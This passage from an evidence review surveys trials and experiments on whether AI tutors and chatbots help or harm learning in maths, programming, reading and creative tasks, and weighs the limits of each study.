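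Google had earlier tested an AI tutor with Eedi, an online maths platform, in five UK schools. Human tutors checked every message before the pupil saw it. Pupils using the AI tutor did at least as well as those chatting with a human tutor, and did better on new topics, according to a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford. *Teaching with Gemini* tests software as part of a lesson, while this trial tested it under a tutor's supervision. Both provide little evidence about pupils using ChatGPT alone at home. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the report on the UK trial, acknowledges that it offers only a "partial glimpse" of how pupils progress over time, and recommends keeping each pupil on one kind of support for several months.

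### Do guardrails work in real courses?

The Turkish result has persuaded many people that guardrails are the solution. Other trials are less encouraging.

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 572 students studied a new topic. Some could only browse the web, some also had ordinary AI access, and some had AI with guidance. All then took an exam without AI. On average, AI made no difference to their scores. Contractor and Reyes put the effects at 0.04 SD for ordinary access and −0.12 SD for guided access, so guided access did no better than ordinary access and may have done slightly worse.

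Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from guided access, while men and students with low grades benefited less or did worse. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. Those who pasted the questions into the chatbot got through more of them but then did worse in the exam, which matches what happened in Turkey. Students chose whether to paste, though, so pasting may not have caused the lower scores. The study was a single laboratory session, so it can't show how guidance would affect students over a term.

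Several trials have run for longer or with real classes. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) tested a tutor for students learning to write mathematical proofs. The other results in this table come from Walker and colleagues.

| Course | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University discrete maths, US, one semester, about 150 students (Chen and colleagues) | AI feedback on proofs and a maths chatbot, against neither | Better homework, no significant effect on the exam |
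| Maths practice platform, US, grades 6–8, 6,997 pupils | An AI tutor giving hints and explanations, against the same platform without it | Fewer questions completed, no overall gain on a later test |
| Physics and English, Germany, grades 7–9, 241 pupils | ChatGPT with added prompts about study strategies or the value of the subject, against standard ChatGPT | No significant difference in knowledge |
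| Python programming, Taiwan, five months, 770 high school pupils | An AI tutor with problems in an order adapted to the pupil, against the same tutor with a fixed order | 0.15 SD higher on an unaided test with the adapted order |
| Online economics, Turkey, one semester, 28,833 undergraduates | Personalised AI messages with feedback and study advice, against the standard course | Slightly higher midterm scores, no significant effect on the final exam |

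None of these trials found that AI support harmed learning, but the gains were small or absent. In the proof course, as with GPT Tutor in Turkey, students did better work while the AI was available but got the same exam results as students without it. Less confident students used the proof feedback more, which is encouraging because Chen and colleagues link this kind of use to higher exam scores. Students decided how much to use it, though, so the link may reflect how hard they worked.

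In the US maths trial, the AI tutor produced a gain only among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under that rule, pupils can't skip a problem because a hint made it look easy. The gain was limited to one practised item, so it would be a mistake to base a policy on it.

An online experiment with 199 US college students produced a directly conflicting result. Those who got the correct answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those who got encouragement and hints first. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the guidance matters more than the type of tool. Teachers wrote GPT Tutor's guidance for each problem, whereas AI generated the hints in the online experiment, and students eventually got the answer anyway. The German prompts added advice on how to study but didn't change what the chatbot taught.

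This seems plausible, which is a problem for schools that hope to buy products with guardrails built in. Most products don't include the solution and likely mistakes for every exercise, presumably because writing them out is a lot of work. Another possible explanation is that hints help mainly when pupils would otherwise copy. College students who have volunteered for an experiment may read an explanation, while a 15-year-old with a graded worksheet may only want the final answer.

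Schools can also try to change how students use AI instead of changing the AI. In a Chilean econometrics course, a researcher built a course assistant and encouraged a random selection of students to use it before the midterm. They used it more, but their academic performance did not improve, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*. Guiding how students used the assistant helped more than encouraging them to use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), the paper on the trial, covers seven sections of one course at a selective university, where students may take advice more readily than most.

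Trials like these are scarce partly because students object when classmates get an advantage. In the Hungarian course studied in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025), one randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT in class and in the exam and the other could not, with a points adjustment if one group did worse. The researchers still had to revise the experiment midway after complaints.

### Twelve weeks of chess

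The trials so far concern school subjects, and most cover a few hours of practice. Young artists practise one thing for years, usually by choice. The closest case to this kind of practice is a 12-week chess programme that Poulidis and colleagues (2025) ran with chess clubs. Osbert Bastani, one of the researchers, also worked on the Turkish trial.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month trial in which all students trained on a platform that gave AI tips automatically at key moments. One group could also ask for help whenever they liked, including the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Those students gained 30%, while students who received only the automatic tips gained 64%.

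Part of the reason may be that they practised less. Glessmer (2026), in notes on the paper, reports that students who could ask for help played 24% fewer training games. They also seem to have noticed a problem, since the largest group of them, 40%, chose "no tips" when the researchers asked which kind of training they would prefer in future. The Turkish pupils were less aware of the problem, but they had only four sessions.

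Motivation helped somewhat. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the programme lost much less from being able to ask for help, though they still learned less than similar students who couldn't, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Skill gave no protection, since beginners and advanced players both relied on the tips too much. This suggests that love of the craft should reduce the harm to young artists, but that skill may not.

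The trial had no randomly chosen group that trained on the platform without AI, so it can't show whether automatic tips are better than no tips. Glessmer points out that both groups improved more than students outside the study. But those students had no access to the platform, so the difference may come from the training games rather than the AI.

Chess is also easier for software to teach than art. A program can rank the possible moves, so it can tell when a player is about to make a mistake and step in. It is harder to tell when a drawing has gone wrong, and a teacher may want the student to find that out by finishing it. The effect of offering help on request probably carries over to art. The chess students chose help too often, even though they had joined a club because they liked the game, and a drawing app that corrects a hand on request gives students the same choice at every difficult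 moment.

### When the teacher has the AI

Teachers can also hand over their part of the work to AI. Sungu and colleagues tested this in a ten-week trial in spring 2025, reported in "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a draft paper released in June 2026. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in grades 5 to 12 at a chain of private schools in Turkey. About half the teachers, chosen at random, got a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, and the others taught as usual.

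Pupils whose teachers had access to the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, interesting and important, although nobody had told them about the assistant. This drop in motivation was modest, but larger where teachers had already used AI heavily. Average scores on standardised exams did not change, but scores and confidence fell among pupils of teachers whose classes had lower marks before the trial.

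Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, and according to Walker and colleagues they accepted its output with little revision. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu suggests that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft while weaker teachers may use it unchanged, and that uniform material without a teacher's own voice is duller. These are guesses, because the researchers did not watch lessons or analyse the materials.

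The comparison is also less clear because teachers in the other group were free to use other AI tools. Sungu thinks this may make the harm look smaller than it is. It could equally mean that the trial mostly measures the faults of one assistant.

Other trials with teachers turned out better. In England, science teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 25 minutes (31%) less per week preparing lessons, and the researchers detected no fall in the quality of their plans. In a US trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, some tutors received live suggestions about what to say next. Their pupils were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils of weaker tutors gained the most, whereas the Turkish assistant hurt pupils of weaker teachers. A tutor who gets a suggestion during a session still has to teach and can learn from it, while a teacher who prints out a finished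 worksheet may not even read it closely. The distinction between scaffolding and substitution may apply to teachers as well as pupils, but the trials differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### What the Stanford review found

Walker and colleagues reviewed the research for Stanford's AI Hub for Education. By the end of June 2026, the hub had collected 1,686 papers on AI in schools, but only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. The hub's March review had found 20, the count that Barnard and colleagues cited. Of the 52 papers, 42 tested AI for students and 12 tested AI for teachers, with two counted in both groups.

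AI appears more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use helps or harms consistently. Some trials of AI as a learning aid found immediate gains, while others found no advantage over textbooks or ordinary practice software. Some gains lasted three days to a week. The evidence on using AI to produce work mostly points towards harm, and includes short experiments and a study of records from a US maths platform.

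Students in these trials also often enjoyed AI more and thought it more useful, without learning more. Schools usually judge software by asking whether pupils and teachers like it. Such a survey would have made GPT Tutor look like a clear success and would not have shown the harm from GPT Base.

The review has considerable limits. The hub draws mainly on preprints, which outside experts have not yet checked, and an AI model did the first screening, so researchers never looked at some of the papers. Its tables also omit relevant trials, including the physics, Nigerian and chess trials and the one by Franco and colleagues. Two of these four found gains, one found no effect and one found a loss from extra help, so adding them would probably not change the overall picture, but the count of 52 studies is incomplete.

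Most of the new student trials took place in universities, and only five were in US schools. Science and computing have overtaken maths and literacy as the most common subjects. The review reports little about which students gain and which lose, and Walker and colleagues say that the evidence does not yet show whether gains last. None of the 52 papers tests drawing, music or fiction, and the chess programme is about the closest trial to those subjects.

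### The retracted meta-analysis

A meta-analysis published in May 2025 gave a much more optimistic answer. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University pooled the results of 51 studies in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a Nature group journal, and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning. Microsoft cited the paper in its review for educators. Government Technology reported that the paper also suggested governments could promote ChatGPT in education.

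The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The *Retraction Note* says that Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic had raised discrepancies in the meta-analysis that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The authors did not respond to the journal. The note does not list the discrepancies, so readers can't tell from it whether the true effect is smaller, absent or negative. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* quotes a critic who complained that educators and parents needed good evidence and got "substandard research".

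Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that all 39 meta-analyses on AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references that did not exist. Together, the 14 have been cited more than 3,000 times.

Many of the pooled studies could not have shown whether AI helps learning. In one, researchers compared nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor who used AI to students who had no study sessions. In another, students who chatted with a bot reported less anxiety, which isn't a measure of learning. O'Neill also found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, so researchers who found no effect would have had less reason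 to submit.

Even an accurate average might not mean much. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compares calculating one to asking whether maths education works, which depends on how people teach it. Pooling GPT Base with GPT Tutor would give an average exam loss of about 3 marks out of 100, which matches neither group's result. O'Neill is now running his own meta-analysis of well-designed experiments, and Barshay reports that his results so far are much less positive than the published ones.

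## Short experiments that remove the AI before the test

Classroom trials take months to arrange, and their results mix the effect of the AI with the effects of the teacher, the timetable and the other pupils. Many researchers instead run experiments that take about an hour. They choose at random which volunteers can use a chatbot for a set of exercises, then give everyone the same test without it.

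The results conflict. American adults who practised fractions with AI did worse afterwards than those who practised without it, while undergraduates who used it to study topics such as gene editing did better.

### Fractions and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from 3/5 + 1/4 up to problems such as (3/4 − 1/2) × (1/3 + 1/6). Just over half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

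People could also skip problems. Their pay didn't depend on their score and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results on the final problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved alone, after practice with AI | Solved alone, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI |
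|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is misleading. The researchers wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass that check by copying its answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Removing more of the weak people from the group without AI would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect.

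To fix this, they recruited 667 new people and gave them three easy problems before anyone had AI. They dropped anyone who got all three wrong or failed an attention check, which was about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions that group had already seen, then removed it before the test so that both groups saw the screen change.

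The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.2 SD, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.36 SD. The loss is probably real, but much of the original gap seems to have come from the dropouts. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

In the reading experiment, people read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video game tournaments are a sport, and chose how one author would answer the other. One group answered five of these questions with AI and the other without, and then both groups did three more without it. On those three, the AI group got fewer right and skipped more, and both differences were statistically significant. Still, an 8% skip rate on three questions among 85 people is only about 20 skipped questions.

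Skipped problems counted as wrong, so extra skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might give up sooner after using AI partly because they get used to answers that take seconds, which makes ordinary effort feel slow, and partly because they never find out what they can manage alone. A simpler explanation is annoyance, since people had just lost a tool that gave perfect answers. Taking three old solutions away from the other group doesn't fully match that loss.

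The participants were adults who had learned fractions at school, so the practice mostly reminded them of rules they once knew. One of the three test problems was also identical to a practice problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence about warming up and willingness to try than about learning something new.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the repeated fractions experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used it.

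| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No-AI group, for comparison | – | 77% | 7% |

The 12-point deficit among people who asked for answers, and the lack of one among those who asked for hints, may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each approach. People who ignored the AI practised in much the same way as the no-AI group but still scored 12 points higher. An unused chatbot can't have taught them anything, so they were presumably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The groups had scored about the same on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test can't reliably detect differences of this size.

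Like Contractor and Reyes's students, these people chose how to use the AI, so comparisons between types of user don't show cause and effect.

The randomized comparison still gives a rough estimate of the effect of asking for answers. If the AI made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the whole 6-point gap comes from the 61% who asked for answers, an average of about 10 points each. That is close to the 12 in the table.

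### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several parts of a program at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks. All could search the web, and half also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

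The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a large effect (0.74 SD) that Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI typically hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught the ideas that the quiz covered. This fits older research on desirable difficulties.

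From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What the developers did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
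| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last row suggests that a learner can still learn from work the AI produced if she then studies it. This would be very useful if it held up, but it is based on two people. The third row also has an obvious alternative explanation, since developers who were struggling with Trio had more reason to keep asking the AI to fix things. Developers who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it in, so copying line by line doesn't seem to have worked as practice here.

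Unlike the Turkish pupils with the unrestricted chatbot, the developers seem to have noticed the problem. Some who had used AI wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

In his critique *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people who hand a task over learn less from it, but thinks this is obvious. He objects more to the finding on speed, because many AI users spent their time retyping code. Without them, he calculates, the AI group was 25% faster. He also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model and that the developers had little reason to learn Trio, because the study paid them a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could.

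His most interesting argument is that a developer who learns only 75% as much from each task but does twice as many may learn more overall. She would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. Developers could well do that many more at work, but it is much less likely at school, because pupils who finish their homework early don't usually take on more.

The researchers' trial runs also suggest that online experiments in general have trouble keeping people from using AI. In the first run, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite stricter warnings. To stop this, the researchers switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI or other help where it wasn't allowed. Those people had little to gain from cheating, but some probably cheated anyway, which could have made the measured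 loss either too large or too small.

### Undergraduates who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates. On a test straight after the session, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7 points out of 100 (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56. A week later they were still 4 points (0.21 SD) ahead, but the plausible range for this later gain runs from just below zero to about 0.44 SD, so the true gain might be zero.

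The gain on the immediate test may be inflated, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. In the session a week later, nobody admitted to breaking the rules and the supervisors caught nobody, so the smaller gain measured then is probably more trustworthy.

The essays show a similar pattern. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but AI had written some of that text. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the AI group's essays still scored 0.24 SD higher, though this difference too could be due to chance.

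The students who had AI write for them scored highest on their first essays, 1.5 SD above the no-AI group. A week later, their essays and test scores were slightly worse than the no-AI group's. Students who used AI mainly for explanations wrote first essays hardly better than the no-AI group's, but they mostly kept their lead on the test. Contractor and Reyes's model of tutoring and delegation predicts this pattern. But only seven students had AI do the work throughout, compared with 46 who used it mainly as a helper, and students chose how to use it.

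Students in both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but those with AI spent about 5% less of their time writing and about 4% more reading and searching. The AI group also enjoyed the task more.

Students who had not been given AI thought, on average, that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25 points. The actual gain was about 4 points, and students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.

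Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other randomised experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD, so their own result is not unusual. However, that average includes both ordinary chatbots and tutors built for teaching, and a pupil using ChatGPT at home has only an ordinary chatbot.

### Reading, note-taking and memory

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues compared using a chatbot with taking notes, which pupils already do. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England and analysed data from 344. Each pupil studied two short history texts, on apartheid and the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil used a chatbot for one text. For the other, some took notes and the rest took notes while also using the chatbot.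 Three days later they took a surprise test.

Pupils understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. According to Contractor and Reyes, taking notes as well as using the chatbot raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Yet most pupils preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it helped them more.

The study cannot show that the chatbot did any harm, because no group simply read the text. Note-taking is a well-tested way to learn, so the chatbot could have been better than plain reading and still worse than note-taking. The researchers left out a reading-only group partly because they couldn't recruit enough pupils. They used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Any current chatbot can explain a 400-word text at least as well, but a better explanation doesn't make a pupil write anything down. One of the researchers argued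 in Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context* for combining AI with established methods, which matches the result.

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to learn about AI either with ChatGPT as a study aid or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise memory test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a larger gap than in the repeated fractions experiment and after a longer delay.

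Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, reports that AI can speed up the first stage of learning. If the ChatGPT group studied for less time, some of the gap may come from the shorter study time rather than the way they studied. This makes little difference to students, because saving time is one of the main reasons to use ChatGPT, but it matters to teachers, who could ask students to spend the saved time on more practice. The surprise test also measured what students remember without revising, while most students revise before an exam.

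### The brain-recording study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous of these experiments and one of the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes (EEG) recorded their brain activity. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the rest had no tools. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

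Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays, and were worst at quoting from them. They also reported that former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote alone. They called the effect "cognitive debt", a term that borrows a metaphor from programming. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains that "debt" in programming means saving time now with immature code at the risk of trouble later.

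In a comment on the paper by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study with this design needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues contradict themselves about the fourth session. In one place they say the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, and in another they say less accurately.

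The brain results are hard to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections doesn't necessarily have a less active brain. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the unaided group. Weaker connections could reflect less thinking, but they could also reflect lower motivation or a shift in attention.

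The quoting result is more solid but less surprising, since people who had ChatGPT write a sentence are bound to find it harder to repeat. Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence is a good measure of learning. They also note that the search engine group quoted as well as the unaided group, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates cognitive debt.

The fourth session came closest to an unaided test, but no group kept the same tool throughout, and people wrote on topics they had already written about. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of earlier ChatGPT use from the effect of practice, and they are poor evidence for or against lasting harm.

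### Why the results differ

| Study | Learners | Study time | Reward for learning | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions experiment | US adults online | Own pace | None | Worse than the no-AI group |
| Shen and Tamkin | Software developers | As fast as possible, 35 minutes at most | None | Worse than the no-AI group |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | English pupils aged 14–15 | 10 to 15 minutes per text | None, and no warning of a test | Worse than note-taking |
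| Contractor and Reyes | US undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes, which most used in full | Lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays | Better than the no-AI group |

The studies differ most clearly in participants' incentives. Someone paid a flat fee to finish quickly has a strong incentive to ask AI for the answer. Contractor and Reyes's students could win $100 prizes for doing well on tests and had to stay in the room for most of an hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. They had good reason to ask for explanations, and most of those who used AI did.

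Study time and rewards therefore probably matter mostly because they change how people use the chatbot. Ordinary homework differs from these experiments on both, in opposite directions. A student at home cares about learning, or at least about the exam, but she can stop whenever she likes. Contractor and Reyes hold study time fixed, and they don't claim that AI raises learning when students are free to use it to save time. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

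This explanation doesn't fit the pupils in England, who did worse with the chatbot alone even though their time was nearly fixed. The reason may be that they could read its explanations and write nothing except questions. The American undergraduates all had to write an essay, and those with AI still spent nearly half their time writing. In both studies, learners did well with AI when they also had to produce something.

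The material matters too. The undergraduates knew almost nothing about their topics, so a good explanation could teach them a lot. The adults doing fractions mostly needed practice, which an explanation can't replace.

Age may also matter, but none of these experiments gave the same task to children and adults. The undergraduates who gained were strong students, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4, and may have been better than most 15-year-olds at asking useful questions.

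The best evidence on how different ways of using AI affect learning comes from experiments that assign the kind of use at random. Contractor and Reyes found six that pushed some learners towards using AI as a helper, through measures such as hints, written guidance or compulsory notes. Later test scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD in four and did not change in the other two. This supports the idea that asking for explanations is better than asking for answers. But the comparison is with people who used AI without that push, not people who had no AI. In the Turkish trial, one of the four, pupils with hints did only as well as those who had notes and a textbook.

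### From minutes of practice to years of school

Most of these experiments measure the effect of less than an hour with AI. Liu and colleagues worry that the harm could build up over months or years, because each shortcut makes the next piece of unaided work feel harder. But they tested people immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Someone who has just lost access to a chatbot may be irritated for five minutes and fine by the next morning. If so, multiplying a 6-point loss by the number of homework assignments in a year would greatly overstate the harm.

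Gains may also fade. The gain that Contractor and Reyes measured fell from 7 points to 4 in a week, although the figures are too imprecise to be sure of the drop. Barcaui's result suggests that a loss can last six weeks, but the students studied a single topic once.

Shen and Tamkin measured learning over one hour, and they acknowledge that skills take months or years to form. A developer who learned little about Trio in that hour can read the instructions the next day. Schools also return to the same skills many times, so a pupil who copies one set of fractions will get more chances to practise, though the loss becomes serious if he copies most of the sets. The effect over a year therefore depends on both how often students hand over their work and how much learning they lose each time.

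None of these experiments asked anyone to draw, compose or write a story. If AI does make people give up sooner, that could matter a great deal for young artists, because beginners' first drawings are usually bad and they have to be willing to keep going. But the evidence that AI has this effect comes from adults skipping test questions for a fixed fee, a very different situation from that of a teenager who wants to learn to draw.

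## Experiments on creative skill

The experiments closest to the arts are studies of creativity. Most use one of three measures. In the alternate uses test, which measures divergent thinking, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as turning a pair of pants into a flag. In the remote associates test, which measures convergent thinking, they look for one word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The third measure is judges' ratings of a finished piece, such as a short story or an advert.

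None of these is skill in drawing, composing or storytelling. Someone who can list many uses for a brick may still draw poorly. Tests of divergent thinking do predict creative achievement to some extent, but Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) treat them as measures of potential more than of real-life creativity in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*. Judges' ratings of a piece are closer to art, but they measure assisted performance if the person had AI while making it.

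### Ready-made ideas and coaching

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,100 adults in the US and UK, both of which ended in a round without AI help.

In the first experiment, 460 people did the uses test on three objects, with two minutes for each. One group had no help. Another saw seven uses written by GPT-4o and could copy them. The third saw seven strategies from GPT-4o, based on a brainstorming checklist with prompts such as substitute, combine and adapt. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction and did the test on a new object without help. A program trained on human ratings scored the originality of each idea.

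In the second experiment, 640 people solved five word puzzles, the last two alone. For the first three, one group got GPT-4o's answers. Another group got words associated with each puzzle's three words, plus encouragement to find the link themselves.

| Help in the first rounds | Uses test, alone afterwards | Word puzzles, alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made ideas or answers | No significant difference from the no-AI group | No significant difference from the no-AI group |
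| Strategies or clues | Less original and less varied ideas than the no-AI group | 10.6 percentage points fewer correct than the no-AI group |

The loss on the puzzles was plausibly between about 3 and 19 points. The loss of originality was small. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the type of help explains at most 2% of the variation in originality between people.

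Coaching, which many teachers hope will protect learners, was the only kind of help that did measurable harm. In the puzzle experiment, coached people also lost the most confidence in their creativity. Everyone rated their own creativity lower at the end, but the drop was more than twice as large for people who got clues as for people who got no help.

This is only a limited warning about tools that give hints. The "coach" in these experiments was a fixed list of strategies that participants couldn't ask questions about, whereas the maths tutor in the Turkish trial gave teacher-designed hints in response to what a pupil had written. Reading the list also took time, and participants listed fewer uses while they had it, so they practised less. Kumar and colleagues mention tiredness as another possible cause.

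The clues may also have supported learning less than they appear to. Most of the work in these puzzles is thinking of words that go with a word like "shelf", and the AI did that for people. They first had to do it themselves in the unaided round.

The puzzle analysis also seems to count each person's two unaided answers as separate observations, which would make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

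Showing participants ready-made ideas was a weak test of copying, because they mostly didn't copy them. GPT-4o's ideas scored nearly half a point higher than the participants' own on a five-point scale, yet people shown seven of them submitted only about five ideas per object. They may have wanted to think of their own, which is encouraging, but a student facing a portfolio deadline has much more reason to copy.

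The session took about 12 minutes, so it can't show what months of use would do. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a longer experiment in which 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days and again 30 days later. Students with ChatGPT did better than the control group for five days, but their performance returned to its starting level when they worked without it on day 7 and day 30.

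The researchers conclude that ChatGPT limits creative ability in the long run, but the students' performance only returned to baseline, which shows no lasting gain rather than a loss. The evidence for a loss is that their ideas became more alike and stayed that way after they no longer had ChatGPT. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on performance in either direction.

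### Better work, but more alike

Young designers get a similar short-term boost. In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024) had 36 designers, nearly all under 30, make social media adverts for a research group. Each had one 25-minute session with ChatGPT's image generator and one without AI, in random order. Five members of the research group rated the adverts without knowing which were made with AI.

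Raters found the AI-supported adverts 13% more creative and 23% "weirder", but no more useful or attractive. Some of the comments were complaints about clutter and illegible text.

After each session, the designers also took the uses test and an anagram test without AI. Overall, they scored the same whether or not they had just used AI. Designers who had never used AI design tools listed more uses after the AI session (about 14, compared with 12.5), but there were only 12 such designers, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. Since every designer did both sessions, half of them used AI before their session without it. Any lasting effect of AI would therefore have shown up in both sets of scores, so the experiment can only detect effects that fade quickly. It also didn't test whether anyone had become better at design.

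*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced more creative work than people working without it, by 0.27 SD, which would move an average person to about the 61st percentile. The plausible range is from almost zero to 0.53 SD, and removing any one of certain studies makes the gain statistically uncertain.

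| Who or what | Gain in creativity from working with AI |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.65 SD |
| People from universities | None (−0.06) |
| People in business | None (−0.02) |
| Ideas for products | 0.74 SD |
| Creative writing | None (0.05) |

Laypeople are the closest match for beginners in an art. If they gain the most from AI, then those who most need practice are also more tempted to let AI do the exercise, because it improves their immediate results the most. The pooled studies measured work done with AI, so they don't show what laypeople could do afterwards without it.

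Ideas from people who used AI were also less varied, by 0.86 SD, a much larger effect than the gain in creativity. The estimate rests on only six comparisons from four studies, but it stayed clearly negative when Holzner and colleagues left out any one of them. In one of the four studies, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write eight-sentence stories, some with story ideas from AI. The AI ideas made individual stories more creative but made the stories less diverse as a group.

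If thirty students all use the same good idea, each story may be better than the student would have written alone, even though the stories as a set are less varied. *The convergence paradox* warns against treating this loss of variety as a loss of individual ability. Variety is a property of the set, and each student may still be just as able to think of something else. A teacher who reads all thirty stories can notice the sameness, but a student who sees only her own can't.

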